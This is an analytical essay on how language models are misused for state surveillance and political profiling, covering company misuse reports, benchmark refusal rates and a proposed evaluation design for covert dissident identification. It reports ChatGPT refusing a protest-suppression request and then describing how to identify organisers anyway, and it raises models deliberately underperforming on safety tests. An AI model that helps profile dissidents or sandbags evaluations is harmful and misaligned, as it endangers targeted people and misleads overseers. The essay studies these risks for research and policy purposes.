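Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases mostly support this. For example, a Chinese operation that collects intelligence on religious groups once had many teams of analysts, and now produces thousands of investigations a month with one office and an AI assistant. Its targets included Catholic cardinals,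 Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), all groups that the state has watched for decades.

Cheaper analysis could still change whom agencies watch. An agency that can afford only a thousand dossiers will probably compile them on known critics, but it would have to include other people if it could afford a million.

### Monitoring tools at OpenAI

OpenAI had earlier reported similar activity in *Operation “Peer Review”* (February 2025), which describes its ban of a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Their operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool and to debug code that appeared to run it. According to the pitches, the tool looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights demonstrations, and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI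 could not verify these claims.

A call to attend a demonstration expresses a political belief openly, so recognising one does not require inferring an unstated belief. The model named most often in the tool's code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did little better than guessing when Lee and colleagues asked it to infer party from single Reddit texts. It could still be able to recognise protest announcements. OpenAI learned of the tool only because someone had asked ChatGPT for help with the code, and it could not see whether anyone had deployed the tool, which ran on other companies' models.

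OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published eight months later, describes a banned user who asked for a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related", a category the user did not define. This looks more like suspicion of an ethnic group than inference about anyone's opinions. OpenAI could not establish whether anybody had built the model. In a case that OpenAI (2026) published in June, accounts using the vocabulary of China's public security system were still asking ChatGPT for help with designing monitoring systems.

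### Xinjiang: detention on weak indicators

The best evidence of how a government will use poor predictions predates chatbots. In Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from cameras, phone scanners and informants and single out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app connected to the platform and reported in 2019 that it prompted officers to investigate people who used too much electricity, seldom socialised with their neighbours or often avoided the front door.

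Officials wrote these rules to guess people's beliefs or intent from everyday behaviour. Almost everyone who avoids the front door has an innocent reason. Yet according to a leaked bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two thirds of those flagged.

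The bulletin doesn't estimate how many of them opposed the government, and officials don't seem to have needed an estimate. Low precision protects people only when the operator wants to avoid mistakes or lacks the staff to act on a long list. In Xinjiang, the state had built the camps and was willing to fill them. A language model that inferred political beliefs from posts with a likelihood ratio of 4 might well have been more accurate than the electricity rule, but that would have done little to protect the people it flagged.

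Other Chinese systems respond to more obvious signals. Cain (2023) testified to the US Senate about alarms that notify police when someone unfurls a banner or a foreign journalist travels to certain parts of the country.

### Visa holders in the United States

The US government has also acted on people's political speech, although AI's role is less clear. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*, the State Department began a programme called "Catch and Revoke" in March 2025 to cancel the visas of students engaged in "pro-Hamas" activity. Later that month, it told consular officers to review the social media of all student-visa applicants for links to terrorism that would bar them from entry. In September, it directed officers to take "appropriate action" over noncitizens' comments on the assassination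 of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk.

The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued, arguing that the government was punishing people for pro-Palestinian views. Government lawyers said at trial that the government had no policy of revoking visas for protected speech. A senior consular official testified that the revocations were based on long-standing immigration law, according to GBH's *Judge finds Trump administration unconstitutionally targeted noncitizens over Gaza war protests* (2025). Judge William Young ruled against the government in September 2025.

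In January 2026, Young set the policy aside. An appeals court has put one part of the order on hold, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigated the case. That part would have let members of the two associations quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The appeal was still under way in August, when the AAUP (2026) filed its response.

Evidence from the trial suggests that officials mostly worked from lists of people who were already visible. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* reports that the government relied on tips from two pro-Israel groups, Canary Mission and Betar, to build reports on student protesters. Young found that officials had gone after a handful of individuals for speaking out, rather than trying to remove everyone with pro-Palestinian views. But according to the plaintiffs, whose account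 Duke Law's *Identity of Speakers* summarises, a Homeland Security team reviewed thousands of posts and flagged more than 5,000 people.

Officials can still infer unstated beliefs at the next step. A student who protests against the war in Gaza has stated a view on the war, but may not support Hamas. An official who treats the protest as proof of such support is guessing, and nobody has published how often that guess is right.

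Claims that AI did the flagging come mainly from the government's opponents. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) records the professors' allegation that "Catch and Revoke" used AI to find speech critical of Israel. In another case, three labour unions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which is helping them sue, describe a "vast surveillance apparatus" that uses AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the government dislikes (EFF, 2026). Their complaint is from May 2026, and the unions were still arguing that month that they had standing to sue (Law360, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*). Neither complaint is evidence of how well any such system works.

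A third dispute concerns a person's work history, a much weaker indicator of political belief than a post. From May 2025, consular officers could deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking or research on misinformation. Chief Judge James Boasberg paused the policy in July 2026 as viewpoint discrimination (*Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work*, 2026). Software can easily find a job title on a public profile, but a person may moderate content because they believe in the work or because they need the money.

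### What the companies cannot see

Three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, interpret Anthropic's cases as a change in how governments pursue critics abroad. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on AI companies to do more about it. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) summarises their commentary as saying that AI can replace some of the linguists, analysts and engineers this work used to require. It can also compile information that exiles leave across the internet into reports on their contacts, whereabouts and political leanings. A few staff can then repeat the process every day, and the results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants.

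Pundyk and colleagues take all their cases from Anthropic, so their commentary is an interpretation of the company's evidence, not a second source for it. They note that the evidence covers only what one company could detect over a short period, that some attributions are uncertain, and that none of the reconnaissance is known to have led to a physical attack.

The biggest gap in the public record is probably undetected use. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones it found, not typical misuse, and OpenAI calls its selection a "limited snapshot". Neither company can count uses of models that governments run themselves, as in Mali. Klein told Axios that some operators had moved to open models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them, so better enforcement could make that record less complete.

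The operations that companies catch may also underrepresent attempts to infer unstated beliefs. A request for a stability maintenance report, full of police jargon, is easy to recognise as surveillance, but a request to guess the politics of someone who posts about trucks could come from a marketing firm or a political scientist. The shortage of known cases in which a government searched ordinary posts for silent opponents is therefore only weak evidence that governments aren't trying. Pundyk and colleagues suggest looking for telling combinations instead of keywords, such as social media monitoring together with geolocation and inference of political leanings.

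More fundamentally, companies cannot report error rates because they do not know what the targets really believed or what happened to the people the model did not flag. The agency might learn something about the targets' beliefs from its interrogations, but confessions made under pressure are unreliable evidence. The refusals in these reports are also anecdotes, so unlike refusal rates from controlled tests, they cannot show how often a model would refuse such a request.

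Harm to people wrongly flagged is even harder to trace. Someone the police question because of a model's mistake would probably never learn that a model was involved, so they could not report the mistake to the model's developer. Google and Apple warn their users when they detect a state-backed attack, but the people a government profiles with Claude may never have used it. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

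## What existing misuse tests measure

Controlled tests can count how often a model refuses, which the companies' case reports don't do. Published tests of surveillance misuse mostly measure willingness, meaning whether a model agrees to a request. Refusal rates don't measure capability, meaning whether the model can do the task, or added effect, meaning how much better an operator does with the model than with the staff and tools already available.

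A model may agree to sort a batch of posts into "loyal" and "dissident", label every one, and be wrong about most of the dissidents. Even a capable model may add little to existing methods. Suppose police already find 60 of a region's 100 organisers by following the contacts of known activists. If a model that reads posts finds 50 organisers, and 45 of them are among those 60, it adds only five names. If the model instead found the same 60 but needed only two officers where the old method needed forty, it would add no names but would free 38 officers for other work.

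A high refusal rate is not always good for dissidents, because it can include refusals to help them organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested ten models and found that those developed in China were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about another country. Refusal depended more on whether the request would help people act together than on whether it opposed the government. The models also refused some requests that only criticised the government, although they could tell criticism from organising. A model may still be able to recognise someone who is planning a march even if it refuses to help.

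### SocialHarmBench

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest public test with a surveillance category. Its 585 prompts refer to 34 countries and fall into seven categories: censorship, historical revisionism, human rights violations, political manipulation, propaganda, surveillance and war crimes. The 98 surveillance prompts include a request to design fake online personas to infiltrate political groups.

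The researchers used GPT-4o to turn historical events, such as the operations of the East German secret police, into prompts. Two automatic graders scored the responses. HarmBench gives a yes or no on whether a response does what the prompt asked, and StrongREJECT gives partial credit based on how specific and convincing it is. The table shows the results for the surveillance prompts, used as written.

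| Model | HarmBench: responses judged harmful | StrongREJECT: score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 13.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 18.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 22.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 22% | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 31% | 29.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 39.8 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The paper also gives each model a combined score for all seven categories, but these can't be averages of the category scores. Mistral's combined HarmBench score, for example, is lower than its score in every category.

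Llama was more willing than GPT-4o here, but worse at inferring party affiliation in Lee and colleagues' tests. Ranking the two by willingness would therefore wrongly make Llama the greater concern for accurate political profiling.

Pandey and colleagues left out any request that could plausibly be innocent, so that a helpful answer would almost always be harmful. This makes grading easier, but it excludes most requests relevant to inferring unstated beliefs, such as asking which party someone probably supports.

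### The audit of ChatGPT

Some of the requests tested in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) could pass for ordinary technical work. The audit ran each prompt in a new, logged-out session on ChatGPT's public website, as a first-time visitor would, between March and May 2026. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model these visitors get, so the results can't be tied to a particular version.

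ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of 55 requests in plain language (60%). It answered all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and six of the seven about physical infrastructure, such as camera networks, but only two of the seven about automated monitoring systems. Eleven of the 55 requests concerned disinformation or censorship, and ChatGPT answered four of those. Of the other 44, which concerned surveillance in the narrower sense, it answered 29 (66%).

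Hussain developed the prompts by trial and error on ChatGPT to find out what kinds of output it could produce, and says that a different set would give a different rate. The 60% is therefore not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps people who want to spy on others.

Other tests support this. The same HarmBench grader scored ChatGPT's answers to the plain requests at 57% and GPT-4o's answers to SocialHarmBench's surveillance prompts at 16%. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* gave five models 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

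The tests used different models, which may explain some of the gap, but their prompts differed more. Hall's direct requests were openly authoritarian, such as building a system to disrupt protests and identify their organisers by facial recognition. Many of Hussain's requests could have come from a city's transport department. Models seem to refuse mainly when the purpose is obvious, and a security agency has no reason to state its purpose when it makes a request.

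### Why graders disagree

Some of the disagreement between HarmBench and StrongREJECT comes from their scoring rules. A response that refuses a request but includes a few useful facts will probably score zero on HarmBench and slightly above zero on StrongREJECT. This could be why Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6 on HarmBench and 13.9 on StrongREJECT. A response that complies in vague terms scores higher on HarmBench. ChatGPT's answers to the plain requests scored 57 on HarmBench and 35 on StrongREJECT, compared with 60% by the human annotator's count.

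Other disagreements concern responses in which the model refuses and then helps anyway. When asked about an AI tool for suppressing protests, ChatGPT declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how a system could combine camera footage, phone records and social media to identify organisers. This response would pass a grader that checks for a refusal but fail one that checks for useful content.

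Hussain also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 grade the responses to all 110 prompts in the audit, half of which were not plain requests. GPT-5 agreed with the human annotator on 84.5% of them. Agreement rose to 92.7% when Hussain instructed it to count answers that refuse first and then help. Claude disagreed with the annotator on five to seven responses, mostly because it counted procedural detail that the annotator considered too thin to matter. Hussain added GPT-5 as a second judge partly because Claude had helped write the prompts.

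The audit had only one human annotator, so it can't show how often two people would disagree. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found that model graders agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on a range of safety benchmarks. Agreement was roughly 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the responses.

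### Detailed answers that may not work

Even when graders agree perfectly, they are judging only whether an answer looks like help. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, and a made-up number can make an answer both. One of ChatGPT's answers in the audit recommended a facial recognition threshold of 99.2% confidence. An operator can't tell from that figure how many innocent people the system would flag in a city of a million.

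The audit's most relevant request was for a way to profile the politics of large numbers of people. ChatGPT suggested measuring function words, emotional tone and moral language, and training a BERT-type classifier, a kind of language model introduced in 2018. It then said it could not provide a runnable script. An engineer who works with text would already know this method. Alkiek and colleagues' Reddit tests showed that the hard part is getting reliable labels for the right population, and the method as Hussain describes it does not provide them.

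Hussain coded each answer as help or no help, without rating how severe or usable the help was. The plain requests also called for a single paragraph, or for code, to make the answers easier to review. A single paragraph shows little about how much ChatGPT could help an operator who spent a week asking follow-up questions. The audit could therefore overstate how useful some answers were and understate how useful a longer exchange would be.

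Hussain accepts that much of the content is probably available elsewhere, and that a skilled surveillance engineer may not need ChatGPT. The proposed danger is that a chatbot can combine scattered information, adapt it to the operator's situation and fix the code when it fails. That would help most where skills are scarce, such as in a poor state's security service. This is plausible, and the consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a national monitoring platform found such help worth paying for. But measuring the gain would require a comparison group with only a search engine, which Hussain leaves to future work.

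SocialHarmBench and the audit also rely heavily on requests for a plan, a design or code. But an operator who wants to know people's politics can give the model their posts and ask, as the surveillance vendor in Anthropic's case reports was doing. A model that refuses to design a profiling system might still answer "probably Republican" when shown a post about a truck, and neither study measured how often such an answer would be right.

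### What developers track

AI developers test for some dangers by measuring both what a model can do and how much it adds to what people could do without it. Their safety frameworks list capabilities that could cause severe harm and set thresholds at which stronger safeguards should apply. The listed capabilities do not include surveillance or political profiling.

| Framework | Dangers it covers | Surveillance or political profiling |
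|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | No threshold; handled under usage rules |
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, manipulation, loss of control | No threshold; handled under usage rules |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Not a named category |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It leaves other concerns to the company's Usage Policy and societal impacts research. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report analyses three threats, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

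Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how willing it is to comply with harmful and harmless requests, including requests for help with surveillance. In the system card published with Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic mentions an updated "tracking and surveillance suite" for multi-turn conversations. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

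OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists further capabilities under study, including autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance, but not surveillance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds loss of control and "harmful manipulation", which OpenAI defines as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", for example through influence operations. Finding a dissident in order to arrest them falls outside that definition because it involves no attempt to change anyone's behaviour by persuasion.

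In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Neither framework would have required OpenAI to check whether the same model had become far better at inferring concealed beliefs, because that capability is not on the list.

Both companies treat surveillance as a breach of their usage rules and have closed accounts for it. According to Hussain, OpenAI's agreement to supply models to the US Department of War also bans mass domestic surveillance. Such rules govern what customers may do, regardless of the model's abilities.

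The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks. Emmerson and colleagues list them as weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their description of manipulation includes "personalized targeting", so political profiling could count as a step towards manipulating someone. The Act defines systemic risk more broadly, to include large-scale effects on fundamental rights. A developer could reasonably conclude that mass political profiling qualifies, but the Code doesn't name it specifically.

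### Whether surveillance belongs on the list

One reason to leave political inference out of misuse tests is that governments can already carry out surveillance without language models, as the police in Xinjiang and the NSA did. The harm also depends more on the state than on the software. A list of suspected dissidents is dangerous where police can arrest people without evidence, and a developer can't test for that in a laboratory.

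Hall raises the related objection that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could describe lawful administration or a tool of repression, and the model can't distinguish the two. If developers made models refuse everything that might be misused, Hall argues, many public bodies could not use them, and private companies would be overruling elected governments. This is a good argument against blanket refusals but a weaker one against measuring what a model can do, since a developer can run such a test without changing how the model answers anyone.

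The argument for inclusion is that a government that could never have hired enough analysts to read everyone's posts might be able to afford a model to do it, with savings like those Chen and colleagues estimated, even if the model's judgements were no better than an analyst's.

Current definitions of severe harm also fit repression poorly. OpenAI's includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "arising from a single incident". Political persecution usually proceeds through many separate dismissals, interrogations and arrests, each far below those thresholds. The definition is not strictly limited to these figures, but they make it easy to overlook harm that accumulates one person at a time.

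Developers could test whether a language model infers political beliefs better than older tools such as keyword searches and demographic guesses. OpenAI already draws a similar distinction for biological weapons, between a model that offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information" and one that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance". If the model added little, the developer would have a sound reason to leave political profiling off the list.

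OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than testing before release. That could apply to surveillance too, since an account that uploads thousands of strangers' posts is easier to judge than a single question. But a developer can monitor only the models it hosts. Once it publishes a model's weights, a government can run the model on its own machines, as Mali's government does, so any test of how much the model helps find dissidents has to come before release.

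## How to design a test of covert dissident identification

Nobody has published a test of how well a language model can identify people who hide their opposition to those in power. The design proposed below combines methods from tests of other privacy attacks and tests of how much models help with weapons, but nobody has tried the combination.

The nearest existing test, in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), measured whether models could identify the person behind an online account, not what that person believed. One experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then had an AI agent search the web for each person. The agent identified 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no answer for nearly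 all the others. The LinkedIn links made it possible to check the agent's answers, but no public record shows what someone secretly believes, so a test of concealed beliefs needs volunteers.

### Stating the threat

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers can't meaningfully compare the success rates of attacks on AI systems without first defining what counts as success, which cases they draw from and what conditions the attacker works under. Likewise, a claim that a model "finds 80% of dissidents" means little without details of who is searching, among whom and with what data.

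One threat worth testing is a security agency looking for anyone who opposes the government and conceals it. The agency has two years of public posts by each of a million adults, a population register with everyone's age, sex and address, and enough staff to investigate a thousand people. It can't read private messages.

A search for organisers needs a separate test from a search for people who privately disapprove of the government. Someone who despises the government but has never acted on it is a correct find when the target is disapproval and a false alarm when the target is organising. The base rates also differ, perhaps 30% for private disapproval and 0.1% for organising.

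The researchers also have to decide how much effort the imagined operator can put in. An agency that refines its method for a month could get much better results than one that tries a single prompt, so a test that allows only one attempt could understate the danger.

### Whose posts to use

The participants should be adults in countries where the views being tested carry no legal penalty. They would download their posts from the platforms they use, give them to the researchers and answer a private survey about their politics. None of them would be dissidents, so the test needs stand-ins for dissidents.

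The stand-ins for private opponents could be people who vote against the party that most of their colleagues or relatives support, and who say they hide this from the people who read their posts. A left-wing police officer or a conservative lecturer might qualify. The stand-ins for organisers could be people who helped run a lawful strike, protest or tenants' campaign that is now over, and who never posted about their part in it.

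These people risk less than a dissident does, and probably hide less carefully. Researchers who study weapons have a similar problem, since they can't ask volunteers to build one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend using harmless "proxy" tasks, but only after checking that results on a proxy predict results on similar tasks. They suggest a proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in those results. Their appendix gives a much lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

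A test of political inference could apply the stricter version across countries. If a model's accuracy on hidden views in three countries does not predict its accuracy in a fourth, researchers have no basis for extrapolating to a dictatorship. Even if it does, the prediction may not hold in a dictatorship, because all four countries would be democracies.

The countries should differ in language and political system. A reasonable minimum is one country with two main parties, one with many and one where a single party usually wins. Taiwan would allow a test in Mandarin, but the test would have to leave out questions about independence, because Taiwanese people who travel to China can be arrested over the issue. Persian and Uyghur are harder to test because most people who write in them have relatives within reach of a government that punishes dissent. Researchers may therefore be unable to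 safely test the languages of most concern.

The model would receive each participant's posts in two versions, the original and one edited to hide the participant's political view. Wang and colleagues provide a starting point for the edited version, but their volunteers rewrote comments about invented people, and the researchers acknowledge that some may therefore have taken the risk less seriously. In this test, participants would edit their own posts and earn a bonus if the model then failed to infer their view. Comparing the two versions would show how much sensitivity falls when the same person tries to hide. The test should also measure how much each edit changes the original meaning, because participants could hide their view by simply deleting everything.

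Editing old posts is still different from watching what one says for years. The stand-ins who already hide their views represent the second case, so the researchers should report results for them separately from results for people the study paid to hide a view.

The survey answers are the ground truth, and even a few wrong ones could distort the result. Suppose that 15 of 3,000 supposed government supporters also hide their opposition in the survey. If the model correctly flags one of them, the test will count a false alarm. List experiments can't help, because they don't reveal any one person's view. The researchers could ask everyone twice, several weeks apart, and drop people whose answers change. They could then interview every self-described supporter whom the model flagged as an opponent. They could also interview an equal number of unflagged supporters, so that an invitation would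 not reveal a flag.

Researchers can use synthetic profiles to debug the software and train the analysts before any real posts arrive. Scores on these profiles should not count towards the test's results, because a model can do well by recognising another model's stereotypes of dissidents.

### Why real dissidents must stay out

Posts by exiles or jailed bloggers would make the test more realistic, and many are public, so researchers could collect them without asking. But a file that pairs people's writing with proof of their opposition is what a security agency wants, and a leak could get someone arrested. Even an exile who accepts that risk can't consent on behalf of a sister at home or the friends who appear in old posts.

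Internet researchers have already argued over a milder case. In *Encore*, Burnett and Feamster (2015) measured censorship by placing code on ordinary web pages. Without visitors' knowledge, the code made their browsers try to load other sites that their government might block. According to *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, a graduate student, Ben Zevenbergen, warned the team that trying to load a sensitive site could put people in some countries at risk. The team then limited the measurements to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which browsers often contact anyway. The conference that published the paper attached a statement calling it controversial and noting that the field had no widely accepted rules for such experiments.

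*No Encore for Encore* (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015) concluded that the project had significant benefits and manageable potential harms, and that it did not meet the standard definition of human subjects research. An ethics board that applies only that definition could therefore miss a risk to thousands of people. A test that used dissidents' public posts might also fall outside that definition, and it could do far more harm than one suspicious page request.

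Lermen and colleagues did not run their method on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts. They did run it on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published, which another researcher had already shown were vulnerable to re-identification. Even that exception would be too risky in a test of dissent, because a correct answer could endanger the person.

The exclusion also has to cover some residents of safe countries. Governments profile critics who live abroad, so people with close family in a repressive state should not take part. People on visas in the United States should not take part either, because the government has recently revoked visas over political speech.

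### Securing posts and answers

The myPersonality data, which Kosinski and colleagues used to predict party from Facebook likes, show how research data can leak. The academics in charge shared the data with more than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions, according to SC Magazine. For four years, a username and password posted on the code-sharing site GitHub gave anyone access to personal information on more than three million users. The data were still exposed in 2018, although David Stillwell, one of the academics responsible, told Fortune (2018) that the app had not been in use since 2012.

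That history suggests setting a deletion date before recruitment starts and not sharing copies of the data. Other research teams could submit their models to run on the one secure system that holds the data, and receive only the scores. The system should store survey answers separately from posts, and a separate custodian should hold the key that links them. If a developer's model runs only on the developer's servers, the contract should forbid the developer to store the posts or train on them. Even then, the survey answers should never leave the secure system.

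Even if researchers remove names, anyone who searches the web for a sentence from a public post may find its author, so the researchers can't quote posts in their paper. In *Linking Survey and Twitter Data*, Sloan, Jessop and colleagues (2019) discuss these problems for studies that joined people's survey answers to their Twitter accounts. They treat consent, disclosure, security and archiving as connected, because what researchers may archive depends on what participants agreed to at the start.

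Participants should also know that a view they can safely hold now may no longer be safe in ten years if their country changes. This is another reason to delete the labels as soon as outside reviewers have checked the analysis.

### What to compare the model with

The proposed test has six conditions, all using the same participants' data, because a score for the model alone would not show what an agency gains from using it.

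| Condition | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Guess from age, sex and address | Does the text add anything to the population register? |
| Keyword search | Would a much older tool do as well? |
| A 2024 model, such as GPT-4o | Have newer models improved? |
| Trained analysts with ordinary search tools | What can an agency's staff already do? |
| The new model alone | How accurate is the model? |
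| Trained analysts with the new model | How much does the model help the staff? |

The last three come from Vaccaro and colleagues, who call the benefit of adding the model "harmful capability uplift". They measure it by dividing the performance of people with the model by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means no benefit.

Dividing analysts' performance with the model by their performance without it may allow comparison between studies that measure performance differently, but the ratio can change a great deal with the measure. If analysts find 10 targets in 100 hours alone and 12 in 20 hours with the model, the ratio is 1.2 for targets found and 6 for targets found per hour. Researchers should report both ratios and decide before the test which one they will base their conclusion on.

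The analysts need to be skilled, or the model will look more useful than it is. They could be former investigators or political scientists who know the country and language. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, developers state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers who skip the human comparison have to explain why. The same rules would work here with little change.

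Most existing uplift studies are too small to be a good template for this test. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, eight on biological, chemical or similar weapons and one on cybersecurity. Where the developers reported the number of participants, it ranged from 24 to 100, except in one study of 15 teams. In one evaluation, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

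A result like that does not show that the model is harmless. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter, and using equivalence testing before claiming that a model adds nothing. In an equivalence test, researchers set in advance the largest increase they would consider negligible, then must show that the true increase is probably smaller.

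### Ruling out easy answers

A model could score well because it memorized a participant's account during training. To reduce this risk, researchers could use recent posts and remove usernames. They could also compare accuracy on older and newer posts by the same people, since a large drop on the newer ones would suggest recall. Lermen and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised the share of people their method identified at 99% precision from 36% to 45%. They take this as some evidence that memorization can't fully explain their results, but the evidence is weak because longer reasoning might also help a model use what it memorized.

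A model can also use openly political posts as a shortcut. The test should give the model three versions of each person's text: the full text, the full text without statements of the view under test, and only the posts with no political content. Two human readers would have to sort the posts one by one, because the software that Lee and colleagues used probably missed some political comments. The third version is the hardest and the most relevant to people who avoid politics in public.

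The test should let the model answer "cannot tell" and count that answer as not flagging the person. Leaving people who receive that answer out of the calculation would inflate the score. In the Hacker News experiment, the agent was right in 90% of the cases where it named someone, but it found only 67% of the people.

A test should count refusals separately from abstentions. When Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviewed scientists, it identified 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. They report the other 22 together as "refusals or abstentions", so readers can't tell how often the agent had no idea and how often it declined to help. A developer can avoid this problem by testing an internal version of the model without refusal training. Outside researchers can do this only if the developer gives them access or has published the model's weights.

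A model might also answer but deliberately do badly, a risk that Vaccaro and colleagues raise for safety tests in general. As a partial check, testers could ask the model to infer harmless opinions from the same posts, such as views on school uniforms. It would be suspicious if the model guessed these well but did no better than chance on politics, although hidden political views may leave fewer traces in the text.

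### What to measure

The most important measure is sensitivity at a very low false positive rate. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for this measure in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which studies attacks that try to discover whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They compare an attack that can classify 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses randomly about everyone else with a useless attack that is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05% on a balanced test, so accuracy doesn't show that the first attack fully exposes a few people.

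They found the same problem in a real attack. It classified 60% of cases correctly, but only 48% were correct among the 1% it was most confident about. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified nobody. AUC would have hidden this because it averages over all false positive rates, including those above 50%, which no attacker would accept. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) likewise calls sensitivity at a low false positive rate the most suitable measure for comparing such attacks.

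For dissidents, researchers should report sensitivity at false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and, if the sample is large enough, 0.01%. They should also plot the whole curve on a logarithmic scale, as Carlini and colleagues do, because an ordinary plot squeezes the important region, where false positive rates are low, into its left edge.

The next measure is precision. It needs to be adjusted by Bayes' rule to each base rate in the stated threat, because targets will make up a far larger share of the test group than of a real population. Calibration needs the same adjustment.

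The adjustment assumes that the non-targets in the test resemble those in the population. Lermen and colleagues argue that false positive rates should carry over to other accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often on an average profile. That may hold for identifying account owners, but it is less plausible for identifying dissidents, because a random sample of a few thousand people might contain hardly any of the journalists and scholars whom the model is likely to flag wrongly. Researchers should therefore add a separate group of such people, along with loyal citizens who complain a lot, and report how often the model flags them.

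The last measure is the time an operator spends per correct identification. In the earlier example of a ranked search through a million people, the list held 80 of the 1,000 targets and 999 other people. If an investigator needs two hours to check each name, the agency spends 27 hours per target found, compared with 2,000 if it picked names at random. The measure should also include the cost of running the model. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile for an agent that searched the web, so running it on the whole population would cost at least $1 million. A model that only read the posts might cost much less.

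### How many people the test needs

Suppose the model flags none of the non-targets in the test. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give a formula for how far above. With *n* people and no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model produces no false alarms among 3,000 non-targets, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is just under 0.1%, because a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have only a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of that result. Bringing the limit below 0.01% takes 30,000 non-targets, again with no false alarms.

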